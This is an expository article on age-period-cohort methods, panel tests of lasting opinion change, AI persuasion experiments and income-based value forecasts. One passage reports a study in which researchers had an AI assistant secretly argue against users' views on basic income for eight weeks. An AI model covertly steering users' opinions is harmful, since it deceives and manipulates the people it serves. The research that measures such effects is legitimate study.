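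Grouping ages and survey years into bands of different widths can also spoil estimates of the bends. Survey analysts often put ages into five-year bands but have a survey for every year. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) explains that a pattern repeating every five years can then move from the period effects to the cohort effects without changing any prediction. Statisticians have known this since the 1970s, and Theodore Holford warned in 2006 that researchers may mistake such a pattern for a real cycle. Using bands of equal width for age and survey year avoids the problem.

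Finally, the data can refute some theories. In the invented population, α + π is positive, so aging and the period cannot both have lowered approval. The data also rule out the theory that people become more accepting with age while each new cohort is less accepting, because γ is always 10 points higher than α. Together, these two constraints exclude four of the eight possible combinations of positive and negative slopes.

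### Methods that hide the assumption

Many researchers have wanted a method that would pick one set of slopes without further argument. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (Winship and Harding, 2008) quotes the economists James Heckman and Richard Robb, who complained that such analysts "want something for nothing". Infinitely many sets of slopes fit the data, and choosing one of them, as every method that returns a single answer does, requires a reason from outside the data.

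The most common method is to leave one variable out. In the invented population, leaving out age gives the slopes (0, 5, 10), leaving out cohort gives (−10, 15, 0), and leaving out period gives (5, 0, 15), in which people become more accepting as they age. All three models fit perfectly. Omitting a variable sets both its slope and its bends to zero. Fosse and Winship recommend at least testing the bends, because a variable with clear bends belongs in the model. But finding no bends is only weak support for leaving a variable out, since it can still have a steep slope.

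The omission is often hard to justify for values. *Gender Role Attitudes in Germany, 1982-2016* notes that most earlier studies using repeated cross-sections neglected age, although panel studies had found that people's views on gender roles change during education and after the birth of a first child. Some cohort differences in the cross-sectional studies could therefore be age differences.

A second approach, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, keeps all three variables but sets two categories equal. For example, an analyst may assume that people aged 40 to 44 and people aged 45 to 49 hold the same views, other things being equal. Rodgers called such a constraint "exquisitely precise" and warned that its errors multiply. Suppose there are twelve age groups and ten survey dates, which makes 21 cohorts. If the two age groups differ by half a point, assuming that they don't shifts every slope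 by half a point per step. Over the 20 steps from the oldest cohort to the youngest, the error grows to 10 points. Models with different pairs of equal categories fit equally well, so an analyst can't detect the mistake from the fit. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of Puerto Rico's falling fertility, repeats that these constraints need a basis in theory. According to Fosse and Winship, researchers have often chosen them arbitrarily.

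The intrinsic estimator, which several sociologists and statisticians developed from about 2000 on, automatically selects one of the sets of effects that fit best, the one whose squared coefficients have the smallest sum. No fact about societies makes a set with a smaller sum more likely to be true. The answer also depends on how the analyst codes the categories. Software normally estimates a coefficient for all but one category of each variable and infers the omitted one from the rest, so the sum leaves out one category of each variable. In the invented population, leaving out the last age group, period and cohort gives slopes of about (−6.6, 11.6, 3.4). Leaving out other categories gives cohort slopes from 2.3 to 4.8 with the same data.

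Defenders of the intrinsic estimator, above all the sociologists Yang Yang and Kenneth Land, point to real statistical merits. For a given coding, it varies less from sample to sample than any rival, and its average over repeated samples equals the value it would have in the full population. Yang and Land also write that its purpose is not to estimate the unidentifiable coefficients. That is accurate, but most users want those coefficients, and a precise estimate of something else cannot replace them. A forecaster, for example, needs them to know whether D's members will keep their views.

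The estimator relies on a constraint that nobody chose with heart disease or hepatitis in mind, but some studies of these diseases have overlooked this. *Spatial-temporal characteristics and prediction of ischemic heart disease burden*, a Chinese health study, says the estimator gives unbiased estimates "without relying on external assumptions". *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C* presents its results as free of arbitrary constraints.

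Hierarchical age-period-cohort models have had even more influence on the study of attitudes. They give age a smooth curve, treat period and cohort effects as random draws around zero, and favor solutions in which those draws are small. Because there are always more cohorts than survey dates, a linear trend across cohorts reaches further from zero than an equally steep trend across periods, so the model flattens it more. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* (Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman, 2025) gives the formula for these penalties. With ten age groups and ten survey dates, there are 19 cohorts, and if the random effects have equal variances, the penalty on a cohort slope is about seven times the penalty on an equal period slope.

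Fosse and Winship show the result on three General Social Survey outcomes: no party affiliation, trust in other people, and vocabulary. In each case, the model's cohort effects fluctuate around a flat line. The method produces this flat line, but a reader could take it as evidence that generations hardly matter in America. In the invented population, such a model would lean toward the reading with no cohort effect, and so toward the least favorable of the three forecasts for anyone who hopes approval will keep rising.

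Users of hierarchical models reply that people belong to cohorts and survey years, much as pupils belong to schools. This is true but has no bearing on which slope is right. They also reply that sorting birth years into five-year bands breaks the exact link between the three variables. It does so in the model, but only because the analyst treats everyone in a band as having been born at the same moment. Different bands give different results, as Fosse and Winship note.

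A less severe version of the same idea is the random walk model, which penalizes jumps between neighboring categories instead of distance from zero. With ten ages and ten dates, its penalty on the cohort slope is only twice that on the period slope. Matsumoto and Kamrujjaman compared it with a random effects model and with ridge regression, which they treat as equivalent to the intrinsic estimator. They generated artificial data from known slopes and checked which model recovered them. The random walk model did better when the bends carried some information about the slopes. When they drew slopes and bends at random, all three models failed, and they concluded that no method suits every case. This failure is expected because bends carry information about slopes only if some real process connects the two.

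Masters and Powers (2020), in *Clarifying assumptions in age-period-cohort analyses and validating results*, blame much of the long dispute on researchers who neither state their assumptions clearly nor check their results thoroughly. In research on values, these failures are most dangerous when a method's built-in assumptions favor the result the researcher expected.

### Bounds

An analyst can state a weaker assumption and accept a range as the answer. Suppose there is good reason to believe that aging lowers approval in the invented population by between 0 and 5 points per 20-year step. Since α + π = 5 and γ − α = 10, the period and cohort slopes must each lie between 5 and 10. Cohort effects then account for between a third and two-thirds of the 15-point rise, and if the period effect stops, the next average will be between 50% and 55%. The assumption rules out the reading with no cohort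 effect but leaves the other two possible.

Sometimes assuming only the direction of an effect is enough to limit the possible slopes. If aging doesn't raise approval, π is at least 5 and γ is at most 10. If later cohorts are also no less accepting than earlier ones, γ is between 0 and 10 and π is between 5 and 15. Not every pair of assumptions sets both upper and lower limits. If we assume only that neither the age slope nor the cohort slope is negative, neither has an upper limit, because they can rise together while π falls.

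The bends can narrow the range further. Fosse and Winship give an invented example in which the age pattern, measured as departures from a straight line, has a largest drop of 2 units between neighboring age groups. If the outcome itself never falls with age, the line must rise by at least 2 units per age group to offset that drop. An assumption about the whole shape of an age effect is therefore more informative than one about its direction. But a single odd age group can determine the limit, so the analyst should smooth out noise first.

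Their study of homicide arrests among American men from 1980 to 2012 shows how much can depend on one further assumption. They first assumed only that the effect of age on arrests rises up to ages 20–24 and falls afterward, a pattern with wide support in criminology. This left the cohort slope between −1.5 and 1.4 on the model's scale, so later-born men could have been either more or less violent. They then assumed that period effects did not push arrests steadily downward between 1980 and the mid-1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. With this second assumption, and requiring only that the age effect rise up to ages 20–24, they found a cohort slope between −1.5 and −0.7 and concluded that differences between cohorts were a main reason for the decline in arrests. Anyone who doubts the assumption about the crack years has reason to doubt that conclusion too.

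It is hard to find an assumption about values that people on different sides of a question would accept. There are good biological grounds for believing that cancer becomes more common with age, but no comparable grounds for believing that people become less accepting of same-sex marriage as they age. Even plausible assumptions limit what a study can find. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion from digital technology rises with age, falls over time and falls from each cohort to the next. Because these assumptions fix the direction of all three trends, the study can estimate only their size. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that younger generations are more tolerant can't report that as a finding.

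Weaker assumptions can still cast doubt on accepted results. *Beyond age and generations* (2025), a study of personality traits, assumed only the direction in which traits change with age. Under that assumption, later cohorts were less extraverted and less open to experience than earlier ones, while period effects raised both traits in everyone. A model without a period term would have merged these opposite trends. The study suggests that several differences psychologists had attributed to cohorts may be period effects.

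Comparing two populations can help when they plausibly share an influence. If two countries experience the same period effect, π cancels out, and the difference between their within-cohort changes equals the difference between their age slopes. The comparison does not identify either country's own age slope. *Two-sample age-period-cohort models with an application to Swiss suicide rates* (Nielsen, 2022) analyzes how such shared effects alter what the data can identify.

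Bounds on age, period and cohort effects have two weaknesses that their inventors acknowledge. Data can contradict the assumptions behind the bounds but can never confirm them. The formula also uses estimates that contain sampling error, so the range it gives is too narrow.

### Measuring what age, period and cohort stand for

Birth year stands in for things that can affect attitudes, such as the schools a person attended or the size of their generation. Winship and Harding therefore propose measuring those things directly, using logic from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl's example is smoking and cancer, where an unobserved trait might cause both. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, a researcher can estimate how much tar smoking adds, then how much each unit of tar raises the risk among people who smoke equally. Multiplying the two gives the effect of smoking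 on cancer risk.

The same steps work for a variable that explains cohort differences, and one fully measured variable is enough to determine all three slopes. Suppose cohorts in the invented population differ only because of higher education. The share of graduates rises by 20 percentage points from each cohort to the next, and graduates approve 25 points more often than other people of the same age in the same survey. Then γ = 0.2 × 25 = 5. The data already fix γ − α and γ + π, so α must be −5 and π must be 10.

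The weak point is the assumption that cohort affects approval only through education. Suppose that later cohorts also had less religious childhoods, and that this raised approval by another 5 points per cohort. The true cohort slope would then be 10 and aging would have no effect, but an analyst who measured only education would wrongly conclude that people become less accepting as they age.

*An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* used simulated data on deaths from heart disease to examine this error and two others. One is overlooking that a measured cause depends on more than one of the three time variables. Education, for example, depends on age as well as cohort if the sample includes people who are still studying. The other occurs when something else influences both the measured cause and the outcome. If people from liberal homes are more likely both to go to college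 and to approve, the 25-point difference overstates the effect of college.

Unlike most methods here, this one allows some testing. If the measured causes fully explain the cohort effects, no bends should remain in those effects once the model includes the causes. Winship and Harding's model of Americans' political alienation uses seven measures, including Watergate, the unemployment rate, education and church attendance. It fits well and attributes most of the change to period effects. But the test can't detect a missing cause that changed in a straight line from cohort to cohort, because such a cause leaves no bend. Many suspected causes of changing values, such as rising education and declining religion, changed at a nearly steady rate.

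Combining measured causes with bounds is therefore sensible, as Fosse and Winship do for vocabulary. They used a ten-word test that the General Social Survey gave to 23,824 US-born white men aged 30 or over. Scores fell by 0.122 on the model's scale within cohorts and rose by 0.384 between successive cohorts at the same age. If vocabulary doesn't decline with age overall, the cohort slope is at least the difference between these figures, 0.506. A model with education as the measured cause gave a slope of 0.888. Fosse and Winship treat this as an upper limit because later cohorts also read less and watched more television, which should have lowered their scores. Later cohorts had a clear advantage at either limit, but the exact lower limit is less secure because the within-cohort figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

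### Describing cohorts without explaining them

Ryder thought it was a mistake to try to separate the three effects. Fosse and Winship quote him calling it "a question without an answer" in 1979. Their 2023 paper turns his alternative into a method that reports only the two slopes the data determine, α + π and γ + π, along with the bends. For the invented population, these slopes mean that each cohort's approval rose by 5 points in 20 years and was 15 points higher than the previous cohort's at the same age.

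A model that assumes no period slope produces the same two numbers, but its users would conclude that aging raises approval by 5 points and that a later birth raises it by 15. The descriptive version implies neither conclusion, and it remains true under every reading in the table.

A forecaster can't use a description alone to predict what will happen if the period effect stops, so it doesn't help in choosing between 55%, 50% and 45%. It does show how far apart successive generations were at age 30, or whether a cohort has changed since it was last surveyed, and it is enough to support many published claims about generations.

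A good rule is to report the two slopes and the bends first, as Fosse and Winship recommend, because they require the fewest assumptions. Any separate age, period or cohort effect should come with a plain statement of the assumption behind it, the range of values that assumption allows, and the result under the most plausible rival assumption. If nobody can defend an assumption, the report should give only the slopes and bends.

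## How to detect lasting changes of mind in individuals

Panel surveys reveal changes of mind that cancel out within a cohort, which repeated cross-sections miss. They also remove some of the complications in measuring within-cohort change. Immigrants can't join a panel that has already started, and if a member dies, the analyst can leave out her earlier answers too.

A panel still can't separate aging from period effects, since its members grow a year older with each calendar year. People in a panel also often change their answers for trivial reasons: they misread the question, click the wrong box, or make up an answer on the spot because they have never thought about the subject. Two interviews can show that an answer changed, but it takes at least a third to see whether the change lasted.

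### Testing whether a change lasts

The sociologist Kiley, in *Nobody (really) changes*, explains the idea with a General Social Survey (GSS) question on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion for any reason. Panel members answered it three times, about two years apart. Suppose one member says no and then yes. If she has changed her mind, she should say yes again the third time. If she has a fixed view and one of her answers was a slip, either answer could have been the slip, so her third answer is as likely to be no as yes. Even if nobody changed their mind, half of the people whose first two answers differ would repeat their second answer the third time, and so appear to have changed their minds.

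Of 2,297 people asked about abortion, 424 gave different answers in the first two interviews. By chance alone, 212 of them would have repeated their second answer in the third interview, and 227 did. Kiley counts the 15 extra people as less than 1% of the sample. This is an underestimate, because only the people who didn't really change their minds should split evenly in the third interview. If R people really changed their minds and gave their new answer in both later interviews, R + (424 − R)/2 = 227, so R is 30, or 1.3% of the sample. With the same correction, Kiley's confidence interval runs from zero to about 70 people, or 3%. Few people changed their minds about abortion in any two years, but a rate near the top of that range could add up over an adult lifetime.

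Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turn this reasoning into a test for any question with three rounds of answers. They begin by writing the two models of adult opinion as equations:

- Settled dispositions: answer now = fixed personal baseline + temporary influences
- Active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

In the first model, each influence disappears by the next interview, while in the second it becomes part of the starting point for every later answer. The influence can be anything, including habit or social pressure, so "updating" here doesn't imply that the person weighed any reasons.

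Suppose a man rates a policy at 30 on a 100-point scale and two years later at 50. Under settled dispositions, both answers are equally good evidence of his baseline, so the best prediction for his third answer is their average, 40. Under active updating, the best prediction is 50, and the first answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey combine both predictions in one equation, where c is a constant:

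third answer = c + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The parameter φ is the weight on the second answer. It is 0.5 if the first two answers predict the third equally well, and approaches 1 if only the second matters. The parameter β measures how well the first two answers predict the third. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if they answer very consistently. If c is 0, β is 1 and φ is 0.6, the man's predicted third answer is 42.

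The final step is to fit the equation twice, once with φ free and once with φ fixed at 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey compare the two versions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. If the fixed version scores better, there is no evidence of lasting change on that question. A higher φ doesn't measure how many people changed, because a few people making large, lasting changes can raise it even when most changes are small and temporary.

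### Results from the General Social Survey

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the three GSS panels that ran between 2006 and 2014. On 75 of them, about 40%, they found no evidence of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. By their count, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change on most questions, and no more than 5% did on any question. Their count has the same flaw as Kiley's, but doubling it still gives less than 2% on most questions.

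The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating in years when leading Democrats and some Republicans came out in favor of same-sex marriage. This agrees with the decomposition of the GSS trend in acceptance of same-sex relationships, where most of the change after 2002 occurred within cohorts. Changes in behavior also tended to last. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect her back, and someone who buys a gun usually still owns it two years later. Switching political parties was more lasting than switching between "liberal" and "conservative".

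A person whose values stay the same can still register as updating if the thing the question refers to changes. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, which has the highest φ, is an example. In the 2008–2012 panel, its φ was 0.95. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, so people were judging a different administration. In the 2010–2014 panel, when Obama was president throughout, φ was only 0.57.

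Of the 108 questions with any sign of updating, 22 showed a consistent difference by age, and on most of these, young adults updated more. For political ideology and trust in other people, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. But older people updated more on eight questions, including whether aging parents should live with their children, which many people do not need to consider until their own parents are old.

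*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021) applies a structural equation model to the same questions. The model is fitted to the averages, spread and correlations of all three answers, whereas the earlier test only predicts the third. If people's baselines are fixed, their first answer should resemble the third as closely as it resembles the second. If people update, the resemblance should fade as the gap between interviews grows.

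Vaisey and Kiley analyzed each question separately in each panel. For each of the 536 resulting data sets, they compared the best of two settled models with the best of four updating models. A settled model did better in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Among questions asked in all three panels, a settled model did better in every panel for 69. An updating model did so for only three, which concerned reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, none of which is a value.

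### Changes that the test can miss

The constant c in the equation absorbs any shift that moves everyone by the same amount. If each person's approval rose by 5 points between interviews and never fell back, φ would remain at 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limit, but it matters more than they suggest, because a lasting period effect would produce this kind of shift.

Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, report that support for legalizing marijuana rose from roughly 35% of American adults in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on this question and attributed the trend mainly to cohort replacement, which is hard to accept. If a sixth of all adults were replaced in that time, and the newcomers' support was 60 points higher than that of the people who died, replacement would add 10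 of the 25 points. Support also rose among the panel members, which replacement can't explain because the same people were interviewed every time.

Random error in the answers also pushes φ toward 0.5. For a rough calculation, we can assume that nobody has a fixed baseline and everyone's view keeps moving by small, lasting steps. We can also assume that the variance of each two-year step is 5% of the initial variance between people's true views, and that random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the first answers. The formula then gives a φ of 0.56, in the middle of the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions. Yet after twenty years, a third of the variance between people's true views would come from changes made during those years. A φ slightly above 0.5 is therefore compatible with slow updating by everybody, which a four-year panel is too short to rule out.

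Being in a panel can affect members' answers. Some may form firmer opinions because an interviewer keeps asking, which would look like updating. Others may repeat an old answer to seem consistent, but Kiley and Vaisey doubt that this is common, since many answers are too inconsistent.

The GSS also interviews nobody under 18, so someone who makes a lasting change of mind at 16 appears to have a settled disposition when they enter the survey. *Religious Belief Alignment* (Keskintürk, 2022), a study of American adolescents and young adults, found that their religious beliefs changed more slowly with each year of age. The panel data support the claim that adults rarely change their views on most topics over a few years, but provide little evidence about how they first formed those views.

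### Longer panels

The main challenge to the settled dispositions model comes from surveys that follow people for much longer. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Lersch modeled each person's answers as following their own straight line, so that one person could drift upward over many years while another drifted downward. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues summarize his results in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. Of 428 questions from five countries, the personal lines fitted best for 297 and settled dispositions for 112. The active updating model, in Kiley and Vaisey's form, fitted best for none.

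The change was small, about 0.07 standard deviations per person in ten years. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers typically spread around the average.) A person who drifted at that rate in one direction for forty years would move 0.28 standard deviations, which is modest but not negligible. Lersch's disagreement with Kiley and Vaisey is therefore mostly about whether to emphasize that change is common or that it is small.

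Edelmann and colleagues measured how much of the difference between people comes from change during a panel. They used 609 items from seven panels, some of which ran for decades, and set aside short-term fluctuation. For the median item, change during the panel accounted for 9.4% of the remaining variance, and stable differences between people accounted for the rest. The highest share was 26%. Change accounted for some of the smallest shares in views on gender roles and civil liberties, and some of the largest in satisfaction with life and judgments of particular political leaders.

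Change can account for a small share of the variance even when everyone's views shift, so the 9% figure doesn't mean that only about 9% of a population's trend comes from people changing their minds. Suppose everyone's approval rises steadily by 5 points during a panel, and people's stable views differ with a standard deviation of 20 points. Change would then account for about half a percent of the variance, even though every member changed and every cohort's average rose by 5 points. The share is so small because large, stable differences between people add to the variance without moving the average.

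Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) raise a different problem, which is that panels rarely show who changed. An average change is the product of the share of people who changed, how far they moved, and how one-sided the movement was. An average rise of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that half the population moved up by 0.2 or that a tenth moved up by a full standard deviation. We could tell these cases apart from individual answers if measurement were perfect, but with ordinary survey error they often look the same.

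To find out which explanations fit the marijuana data, Keskintürk and colleagues simulated a million panels with different combinations of these quantities and kept the 911 that most resembled the real one. Most of the change in those panels was toward legalization, but they ranged from small changes in many people to large changes in a few. The researchers also simulated data in which they knew who had changed, then tried to identify those people from their answers. They correctly identified 43% of them in a panel resembling the one on marijuana and 36% in one resembling the panel on abortion. Even with 17 interviews per person, in a simulation based on a survey about immigration spending, they identified 61%. The researchers compare this difficulty to the identification problem for age, period and cohort, because better statistical methods alone won't remove it.

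Panels are more informative when something dramatic happens partway through. In *Generational Imprinting* (2025), Keskintürk used five surveys from 2016 to 2024 to compare White Americans' attitudes toward the police before and after the killing of George Floyd in 2020. Democrats and independents became much less favorable, especially the young, and the change lasted among younger people but faded among older ones. Both models therefore seem to describe part of what happened, with updating among the young and a return to baseline among the old. This is also the process Mannheim proposed, in which a shared event leaves a lasting mark on one generation.

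### Noise in the judgments used to train AI

Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two options, usually collected once. The settled and updating models imply different ways of handling a person who later chooses differently. If she has a fixed baseline, the system should give her old and new answers equal weight. If she has really changed her mind, it should rely on the new one. Always following the latest answer amounts to assuming that φ is 1, but φ is rarely close to 1 in the GSS.

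*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured how often people's moral choices change over days. Participants read about pairs of hypothetical patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as the patient's number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks.

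When participants answered the same case repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the case. The rate was lowest when nearly all the features favored one patient and higher when they conflicted. Even a model trained to predict each person's usual answer perfectly would therefore get 6–20% of individual answers to these cases wrong.

Not all of this inconsistency is random error. People were less consistent on cases that were difficult by their own standards, when they considered more of the features, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less that person's models agreed, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

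In a study by Keswani and colleagues, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out which features they cared about. A developer would want to ignore a change caused by fatigue and learn from one caused by reflection, but both produce the same record of choices. The researchers conclude that developers also need to ask people for their reasons.

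Unstable answers also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each participant's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together. Predictions for the least stable participants usually got worse as more time passed after training.

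Repeating some questions within a session partly solves this problem. Few people change their moral outlook in half an hour, so the rate of reversals within a session can be used to estimate the noise. Reversals between sessions are evidence of a change only if they are more frequent than that, and a third session is still needed to see whether the change lasts. Even then, two weeks is too short to show much about values, and the participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices.

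### Why persuasion requires an experiment

Suppose a panel member opposes a policy in one interview and supports it in the next five. She has almost certainly changed her mind, but the survey doesn't show why. She may have heard a good argument, married someone who supports the policy, grown older, or noticed that her friends disapproved of her old view. Asking her is worthwhile, but people are often wrong about what changed their minds.

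In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one. This gives both groups a similar mix of ages and cohorts, and both live through the same events between interviews. Age, period and cohort effects are therefore the same in both groups, apart from chance, as are the effects of answering the survey repeatedly. Comparing the groups cancels out these effects and leaves the effect of the conversation.

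A delay before the last interview is just as important. Right after a conversation, people may agree out of politeness, or because the arguments are fresh and they have not yet thought of replies. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, which combines 18 experiments, found that about half of the original effect remained after ten days.

Even this design doesn't show that people weighed the reasons they heard, because a friendly conversation might work just because it is friendly. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group that has an equally friendly conversation on the same subject without the reasons. To test for manipulation, they could tell participants afterward exactly how the conversation was meant to influence them, then ask whether they keep their new view.

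### How long the effects last

The best-known evidence that a conversation can have a lasting effect comes from deep canvassing, in which a canvasser spends about ten minutes at someone's door, listens without judging, and asks the person to recall a relevant experience of their own. In 2016 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published a field experiment on prejudice against transgender people, with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers asked some of them to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and talked to the rest about recycling. The conversations about being judged reduced prejudice by more than the average decline in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still present three months later. The experiment is evidence that such conversations can change minds, but few voters will ever have one, so it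 isn't evidence of what usually moves public opinion.

Conversations with AI systems have large immediate effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with members of the public, professional canvassers and elite debaters in text chats about British political issues. In the first study, AI raised agreement with the assigned position by 12.9 percentage points more than an unrelated chat did. World-class debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3 points. Participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so these figures don't show how much of the change lasted.

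In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, participants discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a chatbot that used one of four kinds of argument. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later. After seven weeks only narrative arguments still had an effect, though some overall change remained after eighteen weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. This makes it harder to call the result persuasion, although people do sometimes weigh an argument, accept its conclusion and then forget the reasoning.

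Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under conditions closer to everyday use. They built an AI assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive chat at the end.

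The secret arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open chat moved them by 0.36. The secret arguments seem to have had little effect mainly because there were few opportunities to make them. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy, 40% of people in the secret group never encountered a mention of basic income.

The tenfold difference needs some caution, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open chat immediately. In the 18 survey experiments, an average of half the effect faded within ten days. At that rate, 0.18 standard deviations of the open chat's effect would remain, about five times the effect of the secret arguments. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 three weeks later, so 60% of it survived. How much lasts seems to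 depend on the type of conversation and the delay, so no single rate of decay is safe to use in a forecast.

### Changed opinions and changed values

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policies, and a person can change such an opinion while keeping the same values. For example, a woman who cares above all about poor families might oppose a basic income because she thinks it would take money away from them, then support it out of the same concern after learning that it would leave them better off. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI systems' advantage largely to how much information they could supply quickly, which suggests that many participants changed their beliefs about facts.

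If a value changes, several opinions that depend on it should change too. In *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* (2025), Keskintürk gave 2,414 Americans facts about income inequality and social mobility. The information strongly affected beliefs about the issue it addressed but not related beliefs, even when the text pointed out the connection. Participants seem to have revised one belief at a time, with no sign of a change in an underlying value.

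Two experiments from 2026 asked more directly about values or moral judgments. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with one of three language models and then rated the importance of various values. Compared with their earlier ratings, their priorities shifted 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations away from social interests and toward personal ones. When they later repeated the task without a language model, their priorities had returned nearly to where they started. In the settled dispositions model, the conversations were a temporary influence on a fixed baseline.

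*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the opposite. A chatbot argued for or against participants' judgments of moral cases. Compared with a neutral chatbot, it moved their judgments in the direction it argued for, both immediately and two weeks later. But the experiment can't support a claim as strong as the title's. It had only about fifty participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers. A judgment of a particular case can also change without a change in values, just as an opinion about a policy can.

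To show that a conversation changed someone's values, researchers would need to ask about the values themselves, or about several issues that depend on them, and ask again months later. The table lists the minimum evidence needed for this claim and for weaker ones.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The population's average changed | Two surveys with the same question and comparable samples |
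| The average within a cohort changed | The same, with birth years recorded and enough respondents in the cohort |
| Individuals changed their answers | Two interviews with the same people |
| Some individuals changed lastingly | Three interviews, with more people keeping their new answer than noise would produce |
| A particular person changed lastingly | Many interviews with that person, and even then the conclusion may be uncertain |
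| Aging, and not the period, caused the change | Panel or repeated survey data, plus a defensible assumption from outside the data |
| A conversation changed people's answers | An experiment with random assignment |
| A conversation changed people's opinions lastingly | The same experiment, with a follow-up weeks or months later |
| The reasons given in the conversation caused the lasting change | The same, plus a comparison group that had a similar conversation without the reasons |
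| The conversation changed people's values | A randomized experiment with a delayed follow-up that measures the values directly or through several issues that depend on them |

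## What a gap between income groups says about future values

An experiment can isolate the effect of one conversation, but nobody can run one on the future of a whole society. So forecasters often compare groups that exist today and treat the richer group's views as a preview of what everyone will think once incomes rise. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) uses this approach to forecast values in a world that AI has made much richer. Ghenis argues that AI systems trained on current preferences would preserve the effects of scarcity, and proposes forecasting what people would value if they had plenty, good information and time to reflect.

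Ghenis sorted respondents to the 2024 GSS into quartiles by family income and calculated how many in each said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all". The last column of the table gives the difference between adjacent quartiles as a rate per doubling of income.

| Income quartile | Median income | Acceptance | Points per doubling, from the quartile below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $7,700 | 43% | – |
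| Second | $31,000 | 54% | 5.5 |
| Third | $56,000 | 61% | 8.2 |
| Highest | $139,000 | 67% | 4.6 |

If everyone came to answer as the highest income quartile does now, average acceptance would rise by about 11 points, from 56% to 67%. Acceptance would rise by 24 points in the lowest quartile, 13 in the second, 6 in the third and not at all in the highest. Ghenis treats the 24-point gap between the lowest and highest quartiles as room for values to change once AI brings abundance, but that figure is too large for the population as a whole.

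Even a rise of 11 points depends on four premises:

- Higher income causes the difference in views, and does not merely accompany it.
- Absolute income matters, and not a person's rank compared with others.
- Adults change their views when their incomes rise.
- The pattern continues at incomes higher than most people have today.

Ghenis acknowledges that the correlation doesn't show that rising incomes change values, since education or urban living might explain it instead. But elsewhere Ghenis treats the gap as a sign that material conditions influence values, and recommends using it to project values under abundance. That projection requires the same causal claim that Ghenis says the correlation doesn't establish.

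### Age and movement between quartiles

Age groups in the same survey differ by as much as income groups do. Acceptance was 69% among people aged 18 to 29, 61% at 30 to 44, 51% at 45 to 64, and 45% at 65 and over. The midpoints of the youngest and oldest groups are about fifty years apart, so acceptance falls by about half a percentage point per year of age.

Retired people often have low incomes. If the lowest quartile were ten years older on average than the highest, age would account for about 5 of the 24 points. But students and people in their first jobs also have low incomes, and they are more accepting than average. Age could therefore make the income gap look larger or smaller than it is among people of the same age.

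An analyst can control for age by comparing richer and poorer people of the same age. But people of the same age in one survey also share a birth year, so the comparison doesn't show whether aging or birth year produced the 5-point difference. If aging produced it, the difference will persist in a future population with the same mix of ages. If birth year produced it, cohort replacement will remove it even if nobody's income rises.

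Comparing only people of the same age could also remove part of the effect of prosperity, which the forecaster wants to keep. Later cohorts grew up in a richer country, which may be one reason they are more accepting. If so, prosperity caused part of the difference between birth years.

People also move between income quartiles. A medical student with a part-time job may be in the lowest quartile at 24 and the highest at 45. If she accepted same-sex relations at both ages, she raises the highest quartile's figure at 45 without changing her mind. The gap would then partly reflect which people go on to earn high incomes. To support the projection, researchers would have to show that people's views change after they move between quartiles.

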